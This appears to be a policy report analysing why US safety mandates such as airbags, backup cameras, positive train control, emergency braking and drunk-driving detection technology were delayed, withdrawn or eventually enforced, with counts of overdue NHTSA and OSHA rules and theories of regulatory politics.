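| | Speed limiters | Table saw brakes | Filtered vents | Ergonomics |
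|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law ordering the rule | No | No | No | No |
| Recent disaster | No | No | Yes | No |
| Single dominant supplier | No | Yes | No | No |
| Agency's estimate | Benefits probably above costs | Benefits above costs | Priced benefits below costs | Benefits above costs |
| Furthest stage | Proposed rule | Revised proposed rule | Early drafting | Final rule in effect |
| Who stopped it | The agencies, under a new president | The agency, with new leadership | The agency's commissioners | Congress and the president |

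No statute required any of the four rules, so the agencies could drop three of them without missing a deadline or violating an instruction from Congress. That made withdrawal easier, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because NHTSA has also missed most of the deadlines Congress has set for it.

Three of the four rules were dropped despite favorable cost-benefit estimates. The exception was the filter rule, which had the weakest numbers. In each of the other three cases, opponents attacked what the agency had left out or assumed, such as extra crashes, royalties or the true cost to employers.

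Fukushima had a limited effect. The NRC ordered better vents within a year of the accident, far faster than the other agencies acted on anything. The more expensive filters went into a slower process and lost support as time passed, though Japan required them. One case cannot establish a general pattern, but the NRC's actions fit the idea that a disaster helps most in passing measures that are ready and cheap.

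Without SawStop there would have been no petition and no proof that the brake worked, but its patents gave opponents their most effective argument. The other three rules failed even though none involved a dominant supplier like SawStop.

Changes of president explain why the rules were dropped better than why they were delayed. Republican administrations ended three of the four rules after Democratic ones had advanced them. But the NRC stopped the fourth, the filter rule, while President Obama was in office, and the speed limiter and table saw rules stayed unfinished through all four years of the Biden administration. NHTSA even withdrew a voluntary program for automated vehicles in June 2026, after proposing it in January 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

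None of these measures had a network effect, which mattered most after the rules had failed. Some truck fleets still cap their speed, some contractors still buy saws with brakes, and some employers still redesign jobs, because each gets part of the benefit even if others don't do the same. A reactor filter, however, mainly protects people living nearby, so its owner has little reason to buy one unless a regulator requires it.

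## Safety mandates that survived delay or defeat

In the United States, every new car must have airbags and a backup camera, and trains on the main passenger lines must brake automatically if the crew misses a red signal. These rules took effect only after years in which regulators suspended, repealed or repeatedly postponed them. Firms do not yet have to comply with two newer rules. NHTSA issued a rule on automatic emergency braking in 2024 but now wants to postpone it, and it has not yet proposed a rule to prevent drunk driving that Congress ordered in 2021.

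Supporters of these rules had help that supporters of the speed limiter and table saw rules lacked, such as an order from Congress, a successful lawsuit or a recent crash, although none of these was always enough.

### Airbags and the seat belt interlock

In the early 1970s American cars had seat belts, but most people did not wear them. NHTSA wanted restraints that would work without the occupant doing anything, either airbags or automatic belts, which were typically attached to the door and wrapped around the passenger as the door closed. In 1972 it ordered automatic restraints in all cars built from August 1975. For the two years before that, most carmakers chose the alternative NHTSA allowed, ordinary belts with an ignition interlock that kept the car from starting until the people in front had buckled up.

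Drivers hated the seat belt interlock, which could keep the engine from starting if a bag of groceries was on the passenger seat. In October 1974 Congress barred NHTSA from requiring interlocks and gave itself the power to veto any future rule that required restraints other than belts. Most failed mandates end before firms have to comply, but this one took effect and ended because drivers disliked using the device.

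In 1976 William Coleman, President Ford's transportation secretary, suspended the requirement for automatic restraints such as airbags, partly because he feared the public would reject them as it had the seat belt interlock. Brock Adams, his successor under President Carter, revived the requirement in 1977, to take effect for large cars in the 1982 model year and for all cars by 1984. In 1981 the Reagan administration delayed the rule by a year and then repealed it.

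NHTSA said it repealed the rule because carmakers had changed their plans. In 1977 it had expected them to put airbags in about 60 percent of cars and automatic belts in the rest. By 1981 they planned to put automatic belts in about 99 percent, most of which owners could detach permanently. The agency concluded that it could no longer be confident the rule would protect many more people, and that such an uncertain benefit did not justify a cost of about $1 billion a year.

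State Farm and an association of other car insurers, which pay when their customers are hurt, challenged the repeal and won in the Supreme Court in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). Justice Byron White wrote for the Court that an agency repealing a rule must give reasons that its evidence supports, just as it must when issuing one. He rejected the carmakers' argument that judges should be as lenient with a repeal as with a decision not to regulate in the first place.

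NHTSA had not discussed requiring airbags, the obvious remedy if the trouble was that owners could unhook automatic belts. All nine justices faulted the agency for this. Five of them also thought it had dismissed automatic belts too quickly. An automatic belt stays fastened until someone unhooks it, so it would protect people who forget to fasten an ordinary one. The other four, led by Justice William Rehnquist, found the agency's explanation of that point adequate. They also considered a new president's priorities a legitimate reason to reexamine a rule's costs and benefits.

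The Court sent the matter back to NHTSA, which could have repealed the rule again with better reasons. Instead, Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole issued a new version in July 1984. It phased in automatic restraints from the 1987 model year and covered all cars by 1990. The rule would lapse if states with two thirds of the population passed strict enough seat belt laws by April 1989. Carmakers lobbied for those laws, and many states passed them, but too few of the laws met the conditions. Many carmakers complied with automatic belts at first and moved to airbags as buyers came to want them. In 1991 Congress required airbags in all new cars from September 1997 and in light trucks a year later. NHTSA later estimated that frontal airbags had saved more than 50,000 lives by 2017.

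The insurers could win because Adams had issued a final rule, so the Reagan administration had to justify repealing it. The V2V rule was still a proposal, so NHTSA only had to explain why the agency was abandoning it, which is much easier.

### Backup cameras

In 2002 Greg Gulbransen, a pediatrician on Long Island, backed over his two-year-old son Cameron in the family's driveway. Congress named a law after Cameron, and President George W. Bush signed it in February 2008. The law gave NHTSA three years to write a rule that would let drivers see more of the area behind them. In December 2010 the agency proposed a rule that in practice required a camera and a screen.

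The rule then stalled. The law let the transportation secretary set a later deadline if he told Congress he could not meet the original one. Ray LaHood, President Obama's transportation secretary, used this power several times, and by 2013 the deadline had moved from February 2011 to January 2015.

NHTSA estimated that its backup camera rule would save 58 to 69 lives a year once every vehicle had a camera. The cameras would cost $546 million to $620 million a year, more than the benefits the agency could express in money. The table saw rule was far better by that measure, but no law required it. NHTSA could delay the camera rule but could not drop it, because Congress had already required that drivers be able to see what was behind them.

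In September 2013 Gulbransen, another parent and three consumer and safety groups asked a federal appeals court to make NHTSA finish the rule within 90 days. The agency issued it on March 31, 2014, the day before the judges were to hear the case. The timing suggests that the lawsuit sped up the rule. It came only nine months before NHTSA's own latest deadline, but the agency had missed all the earlier ones.

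Carmakers had to put rearview cameras in a tenth of new vehicles from May 2016 and in all of them from May 2018, and this time the deadlines were not postponed. Carmakers had little reason to resist. NHTSA had expected almost three quarters of new vehicles to have cameras by 2018 even without a rule, because buyers liked them and many cars already had a navigation screen.

### Positive train control

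Positive train control automatically brakes a train if its crew does not slow down in time. A computer in the locomotive tracks the train's position, receives signals and speed limits by radio, and constantly recalculates the distance the train needs to stop. Federal crash investigators had been asking for a system like this since about 1970, but railroads considered it too expensive.

On September 12, 2008, a commuter train ran a red signal in the Chatsworth district of Los Angeles and hit a freight train head-on, killing 25 people. The engineer had been texting. Thirty-four days later, President Bush signed a law requiring positive train control, which can stop a train automatically, by the end of 2015 on main lines carrying passengers or the most dangerous toxic gases. The Federal Railroad Administration estimated that over 20 years the system would cost roughly 20 times as much as the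 safety benefits that could be priced, so an agency could hardly have issued such a rule on its own initiative.

The railroads had some of the same problems as the V2V project. They run trains on one another's tracks, so one company's locomotives had to work with another's signals. They also needed radio spectrum, which Congress had not set aside, so they had to buy it from existing license holders. In 2013 the FCC halted work on some 22,000 antenna poles until it could review their effect on historic and tribal sites.

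In May 2015 an Amtrak train derailed in Philadelphia after entering a 50-mile-an-hour curve at 106 miles an hour, killing eight people. Positive train control, which railroads were required to install by the end of that year, would have slowed the train. Five months later Congress postponed the deadline, after railroads warned that they would stop carrying passengers and toxic chemicals on January 1, 2016, rather than break the law.

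The postponement gave every railroad until the end of 2018. Regulators could then grant up to two more years, but only to railroads that had already acquired their spectrum, installed the equipment and started using the system on part of their network. Most railroads needed the second extension. On December 29, 2020, two days before the last deadline, the Federal Railroad Administration announced that the system was running on all of the roughly 57,500 miles of track that the law covered.

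The conditions on the second extension for positive train control probably mattered a lot. Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood could postpone the backup camera rule without anyone making progress, but a railroad could get its last two years only by doing most of the work first. By then the industry had spent billions of dollars on the system, and repealing the law would not have recovered that money.

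### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking uses cameras or radar to detect an imminent collision and applies the brakes if the driver does not. In March 2016, twenty carmakers, which together sold nearly all the new cars in the United States, promised to make it standard on almost all their models by September 2022. NHTSA said this would get the technology onto the road three years sooner than a rule could. All twenty eventually kept the promise, but the standard was low. A system could qualify by slowing a car by 10 mph in a 25 mph test, and it did not have to detect pedestrians.

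Safety groups wanted a binding standard for automatic emergency braking, and Congress ordered one in the infrastructure law of November 2021. NHTSA proposed it in June 2023 and issued the final rule on May 9, 2024, according to its *Rulemaking Status Report*. The systems must work at up to 90 miles an hour when another vehicle is ahead. For pedestrians the limit is 45 (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*), and the systems must also detect them in the dark. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year and add about $23 to the price of a car. In January 2025 the carmakers' main trade association sued to overturn the rule, arguing that available technology could not meet it.

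On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the date by which major carmakers must comply with its automatic emergency braking rule from September 2029 to September 2031, with an extra year for small ones. The 2029 date stands until the agency issues a final rule changing it. NHTSA administrator Jonathan Morrison explained in the agency's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected." In preliminary tests, 2025 model-year cars had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The agency also asked for evidence on whether the rule is practicable and how often the systems brake for no reason. The answers could lead it to weaken the standard as well as delay it.

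Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance of consumer, medical and police groups and insurers, objected the same day in its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026). Cathy Chase, who leads the alliance, called the delay unnecessary because 90 percent of new cars already have some form of automatic emergency braking and carmakers had more than five years to prepare. She also found it odd that the Department of Transportation was speeding up the approval of self-driving cars, which depend on automatic braking.

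The 90 percent figure does not rebut NHTSA's argument, because the rule concerns how well the brakes work and the figure includes the weak systems installed under the 2016 promise. The comparison with self-driving cars is only slightly stronger, because those cars carry sensors that cost far more than a $23 system. Chase had a better argument about the time carmakers have had. Cars designed years before a deadline usually fall short of the new standard, so the tests do not show whether carmakers could close the gap by 2029. If NHTSA's estimate of 360 lives saved a year is right, a two-year delay would eventually lead to up to about 720 more deaths, or fewer if carmakers improve their systems anyway.

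### Technology to stop drunk drivers

The same 2021 law ordered a rule on drunk driving. The provision began as a bill named after the Abbas family of Michigan. A drunk driver killed the couple and their three children in Kentucky in January 2019. Crashes involving a driver over the legal alcohol limit killed 12,429 people in the United States in 2023, about 30 percent of all road deaths.

NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026) quotes Congress's requirement that new passenger vehicles "passively" detect, without any action by the driver, that the driver is impaired or over the legal alcohol limit. The vehicles must then prevent or limit their own operation. The final rule was due by November 15, 2024. NHTSA published an advance notice in January 2024, received more than 18,000 comments and missed the deadline.

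The law allows NHTSA up to three more years if it cannot write a rule that meets its usual legal standards, but the agency must report to Congress at least once a year and give an expected timetable. Its February 2026 report came 14 months after the previous one and contained no dates. *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026), a column critical of the mandate, pointed out that the agency had still not proposed a rule by late October.

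#### Why there is no rule yet

NHTSA's main explanation is that nobody sells a device that does what the law requires. The agency and a carmakers' group have been developing breath and touch sensors since 2008. Some states are testing the breath sensor in their own vehicles, but the driver still has to breathe toward it. The cameras that already monitor drivers in some cars are mostly used to detect drowsiness and inattention, and NHTSA wrote in its 2024 notice that it was still difficult to tell one kind of impairment from another.

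Even a very accurate device would make many mistakes, because Americans make about 227 billion car trips a year. NHTSA warned that a system that is 99.9 percent accurate could still make millions to tens of millions of errors a year. But by its own figures, one error in every thousand trips would come to 227 million a year, or about one for each licensed driver. NHTSA may have reached a lower number by assuming that errors would happen mainly to people near the legal limit.

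A federal health agency estimated that Americans drove drunk about 127 million times in 2020. If the device caught all of those drivers and also wrongly stopped one sober trip in a thousand, nearly two thirds of the drivers it stopped would be sober.

NHTSA also has to write a test that lets carmakers know in advance whether a car will pass. It has built a prototype device that imitates the breath of a drunk person, but it has no production car with a sensor to try it on. Carmakers have little reason to put an expensive sensor into production before they know what the test will be. The agency has also not decided what a car should do if it detects alcohol while moving, since stopping in a traffic lane could cause a crash.

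Despite these obstacles, NHTSA could, for example, propose a standard with a distant compliance date and adjust it as the sensors improve. Safety ratings may also create some demand before any rule does. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety plans to include features that address impaired driving in the criteria for its top award by 2030.

#### The "kill switch" dispute

The law does not require a remote off switch, as The Dallas Express noted, and the car itself would control any shutoff. Opponents call the technology a government "kill switch," which is misleading if it suggests that an official could turn off somebody's car. Consumer Reports published *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* in response to social media posts claiming otherwise.

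Opponents have a reasonable complaint about errors. Representative Thomas Massie argued that a car might not run for a sober driver in dangerous conditions, according to CBT News, and NHTSA's own figures partly support him. Others worry about surveillance. Representative Frank Pallone replied that the technology in development does not track a car's location or store data that would compromise privacy, ArcaMax reported. But the law's definition of the technology does not mention data, so NHTSA would have to write that protection into the rule.

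In January 2026 Massie proposed barring NHTSA from spending money on the provision, but the House voted this down 268 to 164 (House Democratic Whip, *H.R. 7148*, 2026). In April Representative Chip Roy offered an amendment to repeal the provision outright (Roy, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-27*, 2026).

Opponents of the drunk-driving technology mandate did better in committee. On June 3, the House Appropriations Committee voted 33 to 26 for an amendment to block its funding, and one of the amendment's three sponsors was a Democrat (Moran, 2026, *Freedom Caucus Cheers Committee Passage of Provision*). The committee approved the whole spending bill the next morning by 34 to 27 (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving ‘Kill Switch’*). In July, Representative Scott Perry introduced a separate repeal bill (McGreevy, 2026, *Joe Biden mandated all new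 vehicles come installed with a 'kill switch.'*).

The funding ban is probably not in force. Congress has not passed a full budget for 2027, and the stopgap law in the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026) funds the government only until December 11, 2026. The law continues the 2026 spending terms "with some changes," according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division A*. The House had rejected the ban when it passed those terms. The mandate is therefore still law at the start of December 2026, but it is two years late and could lose its funding in the next budget.

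Mothers Against Drunk Driving, the main victims' group, has claimed that the technology could save more than 10,000 lives a year, according to Moran. That is about 80 percent of the deaths in drunk-driving crashes, so saving that many would require a very good sensor in nearly every car on the road.

### What carried the rules that survived

| | Airbags | Backup cameras | Train control | Emergency braking | Drunk-driving technology |
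|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law requiring it | Only from 1991 | 2008 | 2008 | 2021 | 2021 |
| Lawsuit | Overturned the repeal | Pending when the rule came out | No | By carmakers, against the rule | No |
| Organized victims | No, mainly insurers | Yes | No | No, mainly safety groups | Yes |
| Recent crash behind the law | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Already common before it was compulsory | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, but weaker versions | No |
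| Compulsory for all new vehicles or covered lines | 1997–98 | 2018 | 2020 | 2029, or 2031 if delayed | No date |

NHTSA has been late even with rules that Congress ordered. A 2021 law gave it two years to require emergency braking on heavy trucks, and it missed the deadline. Congress ordered a rule on seat belt reminders in 2012, and NHTSA finished it in early 2025. In April 2026, after carmakers petitioned for more time, the agency moved the compliance date to September 2028, according to the law firm Covington (2026). In late 2024, NHTSA told Congress that no effective technology yet existed for another required rule, on alerts for children left in the back seat. It hoped to propose that rule in 2025, but in November Senator Markey's office (2025) published a letter from ten senators complaining that it had not.

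An order from Congress did make a rule harder to defeat. Opponents of the speed limiter needed to persuade only the two agencies that had proposed it, while opponents of the drunk-driving technology have to win votes in Congress, where they lost on the House floor by more than 100 votes. NHTSA still has to explain itself to Congress every year, even when it has nothing to announce.

Judges helped when a final rule already existed, as with airbags, or when carmakers already sold the device, as with backup cameras. A court could set NHTSA a deadline for the drunk-driving rule, but that would not make the sensors accurate. Courts also could not have saved the ergonomics standard, because the Congressional Review Act bars them from reviewing Congress's cancellation of a rule.

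Organized advocacy by victims did not guarantee a quick rule. Mothers Against Drunk Driving is much larger than the handful of parents who fought for backup cameras, yet the rule it seeks is further behind.

A crash can get a law through Congress quickly, as Chatsworth did, but the effect may not last. The Philadelphia derailment killed eight people just seven months before the railroads' deadline. Congress weighed those deaths against a threatened shutdown of the railroads and postponed the deadline anyway. Fukushima likewise led the NRC to order better reactor vents but not the more expensive filters.

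Voluntary adoption fits the outcomes better than the other explanations. Airbags and cameras became compulsory for everyone only after many buyers had them, when most carmakers had little left to lose from a mandate. But part of that adoption may have been a response to the rules, since carmakers added cameras while NHTSA was writing the requirement and some were probably preparing for it. Firms that adopt a weak version of a technology also do not necessarily accept a strong one, as happened with emergency braking. Positive train control is the clearest exception, since few railroads would have paid for it without the law.

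All three rules that took full effect relied on devices that could do the job by the final deadline. The drunk-driving rule does not have such a device yet, and a working one would not be enough on its own. The 1974 interlock worked as NHTSA designed it, but drivers soon stopped tolerating cars that would not start. Even an accurate alcohol sensor will sometimes stop a sober person from driving.

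## What counts of US rules show about delay and withdrawal

NHTSA's two-year delay on drunk-driving technology is normal for the agency. Congress often orders it to write a set of rules by fixed dates. Counting what happened to every rule in such a set avoids the bias of looking only at famous failures.

### Two counts of the same agency

In September 2020 three senior House Democrats asked GAO to find out why so many of NHTSA's rules were overdue, Claims Journal reported. In April 2022 GAO found that the transport laws of 2012 and 2015 had required 22 rules, of which NHTSA had finished six. All six were late, by about five months to nearly six years. Of the other 16, NHTSA had proposed seven, begun work on six and not started three.

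The two laws also ordered 19 reports to Congress. NHTSA finished all of them, though 15 of the 17 with deadlines were late. It was late with almost everything the laws required, but left only rules unfinished. Unlike rules, reports do not have to go through public comment or survive lawsuits, and they do not require firms to spend money.

NHTSA's own count looks much better. In December 2024 it told Congress that it had completed 38 of 57 required rules, up from the 32 it had reported a year earlier.

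| Completed rules required by | GAO, April 2022 | NHTSA, December 2023 | NHTSA, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 law | 5 of 11 | 16 of 21 | 17 of 21 |
| 2015 law | 1 of 11 | 13 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| 2021 law | Not counted | 3 of 11 | 4 of 11 |
| Total | 6 of 22 (27%) | 32 of 57 (56%) | 38 of 57 (67%) |

Most of the gap between the counts comes from which rules each one includes. When GAO showed NHTSA a draft of its review, officials replied that the 2012 and 2015 laws required 46 rules, but they did not list the rules or explain how they had chosen them. GAO had left out minor changes, rules that only brought the wording into line with the law, and rules the agency could choose not to write. NHTSA's total of 57 is those 46 plus 11 from the 2021 infrastructure law.

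Most of the extra 24 rules on NHTSA's list were probably ones it had already completed, presumably because many of them were easy. GAO counted 16 unfinished rules from the two older laws in April 2022. NHTSA counted 12 in December 2024, and its reports name five rules from those laws that it had finished in between. If those five were on GAO's list, 11 of GAO's 16 were still open, so only about one of the extra 24 could have been unfinished. The five completions would also raise the completed total on GAO's list from 6 to 11 of 22, or half.

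NHTSA also counts completion in an unusual way. The 38 appear to include an advance notice requesting comments on the strength of seat backs, because Congress had required only the notice. They appear to leave out the agency's most ambitious recent safety rule, the 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking, probably because the same section of the law also requires a rule on lane-keeping systems, which NHTSA has not proposed.

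NHTSA said it had issued 37 final rules of all kinds in three years, and partly credited its progress to extra money in the 2021 law. The money probably helped, but President Biden, who wanted more rules, also took office that year. GAO found that 42 of the 47 rulemakings NHTSA began between fall 2017 and fall 2020 were meant to reduce regulation. We cannot use these figures to separate the effect of the money from that of the change in president.

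### The reasons officials gave

GAO looked closely at five of the 22 rules and asked the staff responsible what had affected each rule's progress. The staff cited the priorities of the agency or the administration for four rules, technical complexity for three, a lack of staff or money for two, the length of reviews for one, and the number of public comments for one.

A rule requiring seat belts on long-distance buses was less than five months late, because NHTSA had already made bus safety a priority and done most of the research before Congress ordered the rule. A side-impact test for child car seats took more than ten years, partly because engineers had to develop a new crash test dummy. NHTSA proposed a rule on recall notices by e-mail within a year of first listing it, but then lost interest, and its lawyers were busy with the recall of tens of millions of Takata airbag inflators.

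Five rules are too few to support a ranking of causes, and the officials explaining the delays were responsible for them. The reasons agencies give can also change. In December 2023 NHTSA blamed limited resources for eight late rules, usually along with competing priorities. A year later it did not blame limited resources for any. For example, it attributed the late rule on rear seat belt reminders to "competing priorities and resource constraints" in 2023, but in 2024 it said it had needed more time to consider comments. A 2021 Associated Press review found at least 13 overdue rules and listed opposition from powerful industries as a frequent reason. That reason is not among those officials gave GAO.

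NHTSA's forecasts were not much more reliable. In December 2023, it planned to publish notices within a year on all seven subjects that still needed rules under the 2021 law. It published two, both advance notices, and postponed the other five to 2025. Senator Markey's office later published a letter comparing the overdue rules with the new dates.

GAO thought management was part of the problem. NHTSA set schedules for reviewing a draft rule but not for the research and writing before it, which often take longest. NHTSA accepted all four of GAO's recommendations, but three were still open in 2026. In February 2026, GAO was asking when the next status report to Congress would come out. The Congressional Research Service was still using the December 2024 count in March 2026, so the best public figures are almost two years old.

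Work done before Congress acts seems to help, but it does not guarantee a quick rule. NHTSA finished two rules under the 2021 law ahead of their deadlines, and it had begun one of them, on headlights that adjust their beams, in 2018. It had also proposed a rule on keyless ignition in 2011, ten years before Congress ordered one, but in December 2024 it was still researching how long a parked car should be allowed to idle.

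### Staffing

NHTSA had about 600 employees at the time of GAO's review and 790 at its peak in 2024. It laid off 4 percent of its staff in February 2025 (Shepardson, 2025, *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Laid Off 4% of Staff, Spokesperson Says*). Later that year the Trump administration paid people to leave, which Shepardson reported would cut the agency from 772 employees to 555. USAFacts counted 545 in May 2026, 31 percent below the peak and 8 percent below 2012.

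Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the department had not cut any safety-critical employees. Safety groups said the departures had "decimated" NHTSA. Neither statement included the number of rule writers who left. NHTSA has ten offices, including one that investigates defects, and in 2021 only $23.8 million of its $1.1 billion budget went to rulemaking.

If NHTSA now finishes fewer safety rules, it will be hard to prove that the smaller staff is the cause, because the administration that cut the staff also wants fewer rules. The same problem applies to the Biden years, when the staff and the demand for rules grew together.

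### How long workplace standards take

GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) covered all 58 significant standards that OSHA, the agency that wrote the ergonomics rule, completed between 1981 and 2010. The time from OSHA's first public sign that it was working on a standard to publication of the final rule ranged from 15 months to about 19 years and averaged seven years and nine months. Slightly more than three years of that average came after OSHA published its proposal.

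Congress or a court had set a timetable for nine of the 58 standards. Those nine still took 55 months on average, which implies an average of about 100 months for the other 49. The timetables may not explain the whole difference. Congress exempted OSHA from some procedures for at least three of the nine, and lawmakers and judges may be more likely to intervene when a standard is urgent or nearly ready.

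The study's main weakness is that it covers only finished standards. OSHA had been working on a standard for silica dust since 1997 and one for beryllium, a toxic metal, since 2000, but neither was final by 2010, so neither counted toward the average. The silica standard came out in 2016, after about 19 years. Leaving out the slowest projects makes the average too low and can make a slow decade look better than it was. OSHA finished only ten standards in the 2000s, down from 23 in the 1990s, but the average time to finish one fell from 118 months to 91.

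GAO could not always find out why a standard took so long. Revae Moran, who oversaw the study, said the reasons OSHA spent 19 years on a scaffolding standard were "not documented anywhere," according to Safety+Health's *A delayed process*. Several outside experts thought losses in court had made OSHA try to write standards no judge could fault. Agency officials denied this, saying they expected to be sued whatever they did, EHS Today's *GAO Chief* reported.

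### Tests across many agencies

Legal scholars often blame such delays on the procedures that Congress, presidents and courts have added since the 1970s. Yackee and Yackee (2010), in *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance*, tested this claim with much larger samples than GAO's, using data on every active federal rule-writing agency from 1983 to 2006. They found that agencies could issue many rules fairly quickly and that procedural constraints might speed rules up. Their model suggested that any such speedup could shrink or reverse as a proposal got older.

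Those data began after most of the new procedures were in place, so Yackee and Yackee then looked for an earlier period to compare them with. For *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012), they collected the rules that the Interior Department proposed and issued through public comment from 1950 to 1990. They compared the years up to 1975 with the years after on the number of rules, the share of proposals that became final and the time this took. They concluded that the evidence of a serious or widespread slowdown was "mixed and relatively weak."

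In an earlier study from 1992, Kerwin and Furlong examined 150 Environmental Protection Agency rules and also found hardly any link between White House review and the time a rule took, according to The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012).

Richard Pierce, another law professor, rejected the Yackees' conclusion. In the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, he argued that the slowdown is real and serious by any plausible standard of how long is too long. One standard he used was the judgment of people who know what each agency is supposed to achieve, many of whom see serious problems. His objection to the word "quickly" is fair, because a count of months does not show how many months are too many. But those experts' opinions do not measure that either, and people who work on stalled rules are likely to notice delay more than people whose rules went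 through.

Both sides could be right about different rules. Many Interior Department rules are routine, such as decisions to list a species as endangered, and a typical federal rule does not require an industry to redesign its product. Averages over thousands of rules can look good even if the few ambitious safety rules take a decade. The 2010 finding about older proposals fits the V2V and speed limiter rules, which each spent more than six years as proposals before their agencies withdrew them.

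A slow rule is also not always failing. In *Slow-Rolling, Fast-Tracking, and the Pace of Bureaucratic Decisions in Rulemaking* (2017), the political scientist Rachel Augustine Potter studied the timing of thousands of proposed rules and found that agencies tend to hurry when the president, Congress and the courts are friendly, and to hold rules back when they are hostile. She had to infer the agencies' motives from dates, and a controversial rule may be slow simply because it is difficult. But if she is right, some of the delay in these counts comes from agencies waiting for a better moment.

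### Changes of president

Agencies also hurry to issue rules before a president leaves. *The Cinderella Constraint* found that since 1948 the number of pages in the Federal Register has regularly risen in the quarter after a presidential election. Pages are a crude measure because one long rule can fill more pages than dozens of short ones, so the Yackees counted rules instead.

Agencies withdraw more unfinished rules after a new president takes office. *Political Cycles of Rulemaking* (2008), by the law professor Anne Joseph O'Connell, traces this pattern through two decades of entries in the Unified Agenda, the government's list of rules in preparation. Her counts are better evidence that withdrawals rise than of how much they rise, because agencies fill in the Agenda themselves and may record a withdrawal when they have only merged two projects or tidied up an old entry.

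The date of a withdrawal can also mislead readers about which administrations stalled a rule. The Trump administration shelved the V2V rule in 2017, but NHTSA withdrew it in 2023, so a count by year would attribute the withdrawal to President Biden. The speed limiter proposal also stalled under Biden, but the same count would attribute its 2025 withdrawal to Trump alone.

The political difference is clearer in finished rules. *Don't Throw Auto Safety in Reverse*, a document by safety campaigners, counts 29 NHTSA rules that created or updated safety standards under Biden and nine in Trump's first term. The campaigners were arguing against budget cuts and counted large and small rules alike, but a roughly threefold difference is too large to dismiss.

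Cancellations by Congress are the easiest to count, because each one needs a recorded vote and a law. All 42 cancellations through 2025 came within two years of a change of party in the White House.

| New president | Rules cancelled under the Congressional Review Act |
|---|---|
| George W. Bush, 2001 | 1 |
| Barack Obama, 2009 | 0 |
| Donald Trump, 2017–18 | 16 |
| Joe Biden, 2021 | 3 |
| Donald Trump, 2025 | 22 |

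Each of these presidents began with his own party in control of both chambers, yet the number of cancelled rules ranged from 0 to 22. A change of party therefore seems necessary for cancellation in practice, but it does not predict how many rules will be cancelled. The 2025 record also does not show that late rules had become much riskier, since Congress cancelled only 13 of the 22 by the usual route, fewer than the 16 of Trump's first term.

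This count also leaves out most of the failures described so far. Congress cancelled the ergonomics standard, but the agencies themselves dropped the V2V, speed limiter, table saw and reactor filter rules, so those four don't appear in any tally of congressional votes.

### From late rules to failed mandates

Rules that Congress ordered are the closest thing to a complete list of expected mandates. On NHTSA's list, 19 percent of the rules from the 2012 law were unfinished after twelve years, 32 percent of those from the 2015 law after nine, and 64 percent of those from the 2021 law after three. GAO's stricter list has higher figures, with 55 percent of the rules from the 2012 law unfinished after almost ten years and 91 percent of those from the 2015 law after more than six. FMCSA, which regulates trucking companies, was also still explaining in 2026, in its *Statutory Rulemakings Report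 to Congress*, why it had not finished rules from the 2012 and 2015 laws.

These rates measure stalling, since almost every unfinished rule on the lists was still officially pending. An agency cannot easily abandon a rule that Congress has ordered. Congress had not ordered the V2V, speed limiter or table saw rules, so the rates cannot be applied to them.

Manufacturers may also not yet have to comply with a rule that is counted as complete. NHTSA's completed rule to keep bus passengers from being thrown through windows does not bind them until October 2027. In November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the compliance date for its automatic emergency braking rule to 2031, seven years after it had reported that rule as completed.

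Nobody has counted how often expected safety mandates fail, because nobody records which mandates were expected. The Unified Agenda lists thousands of planned rules but doesn't show which ones firms expected to take effect or had started spending money on. A researcher could take every safety rule at the proposal stage on a given day, ask the affected firms how likely they thought each one was to take effect, and check the results ten years later.

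## Theories of why safety rules fail, tested on the cases

Counting late rules cannot explain why some rules never take effect. Five of the explanations offered by economists, political scientists and lawyers lead to predictions that the eleven well-known rules described so far could contradict. These rules cannot confirm a theory, but they can show where it fails.

### Who pays and who benefits

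In the 1960s the economist Mancur Olson argued that a small group with a lot at stake organizes more easily than a large group whose members each have little at stake. Knowledge Problem's *Concentrated Benefits and Dispersed Costs* points out that E. E. Schattschneider had already described the result in tariff fights, where the opposition was "negligible."

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler applied this imbalance to regulation. Voters ignore a policy that costs each of them a few dollars, because learning about it would take more effort than the money is worth. A firm with millions at stake studies the policy and can offer a political party votes and money. Stigler concluded that industries usually acquire regulation and run it for their own benefit. He tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits were lower where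 railroads made shorter hauls and so faced more competition from trucks, and higher where more farmers owned trucks.

A safety mandate usually puts the costs on a few firms and spreads the benefits among millions of people, so the theory predicts that the industry will oppose the mandate and usually win. The political scientist James Q. Wilson thought the outcome depended on how both costs and benefits were spread. *Models of Regulation* (DeLong, 1982), a review of Wilson's 1980 book, describes the four kinds of politics that result. The examples here are not Wilson's.

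| Costs | Benefits | Wilson's name | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread widely | Spread widely | Majoritarian | Drunk-driving technology |
| Concentrated | Concentrated | Interest group | Europe's car radio vote |
| Spread widely | Concentrated | Client | Oil import quotas |
| Concentrated | Spread widely | Entrepreneurial | Reactor filters |

Reactor filters fit the prediction, and so do table saw brakes, which most saw makers fought. Airbags fit Wilson's version, because insurers had enough at stake to sue. Truck speed limiters fit badly, because large fleets petitioned for the rule and lost to thousands of independent drivers. Olson expected such scattered groups to lose, although each driver had a good part of a paycheck at stake. Train control fits worse still, since Congress imposed it on a few railroads at a cost far above the benefits that could be measured in dollars.

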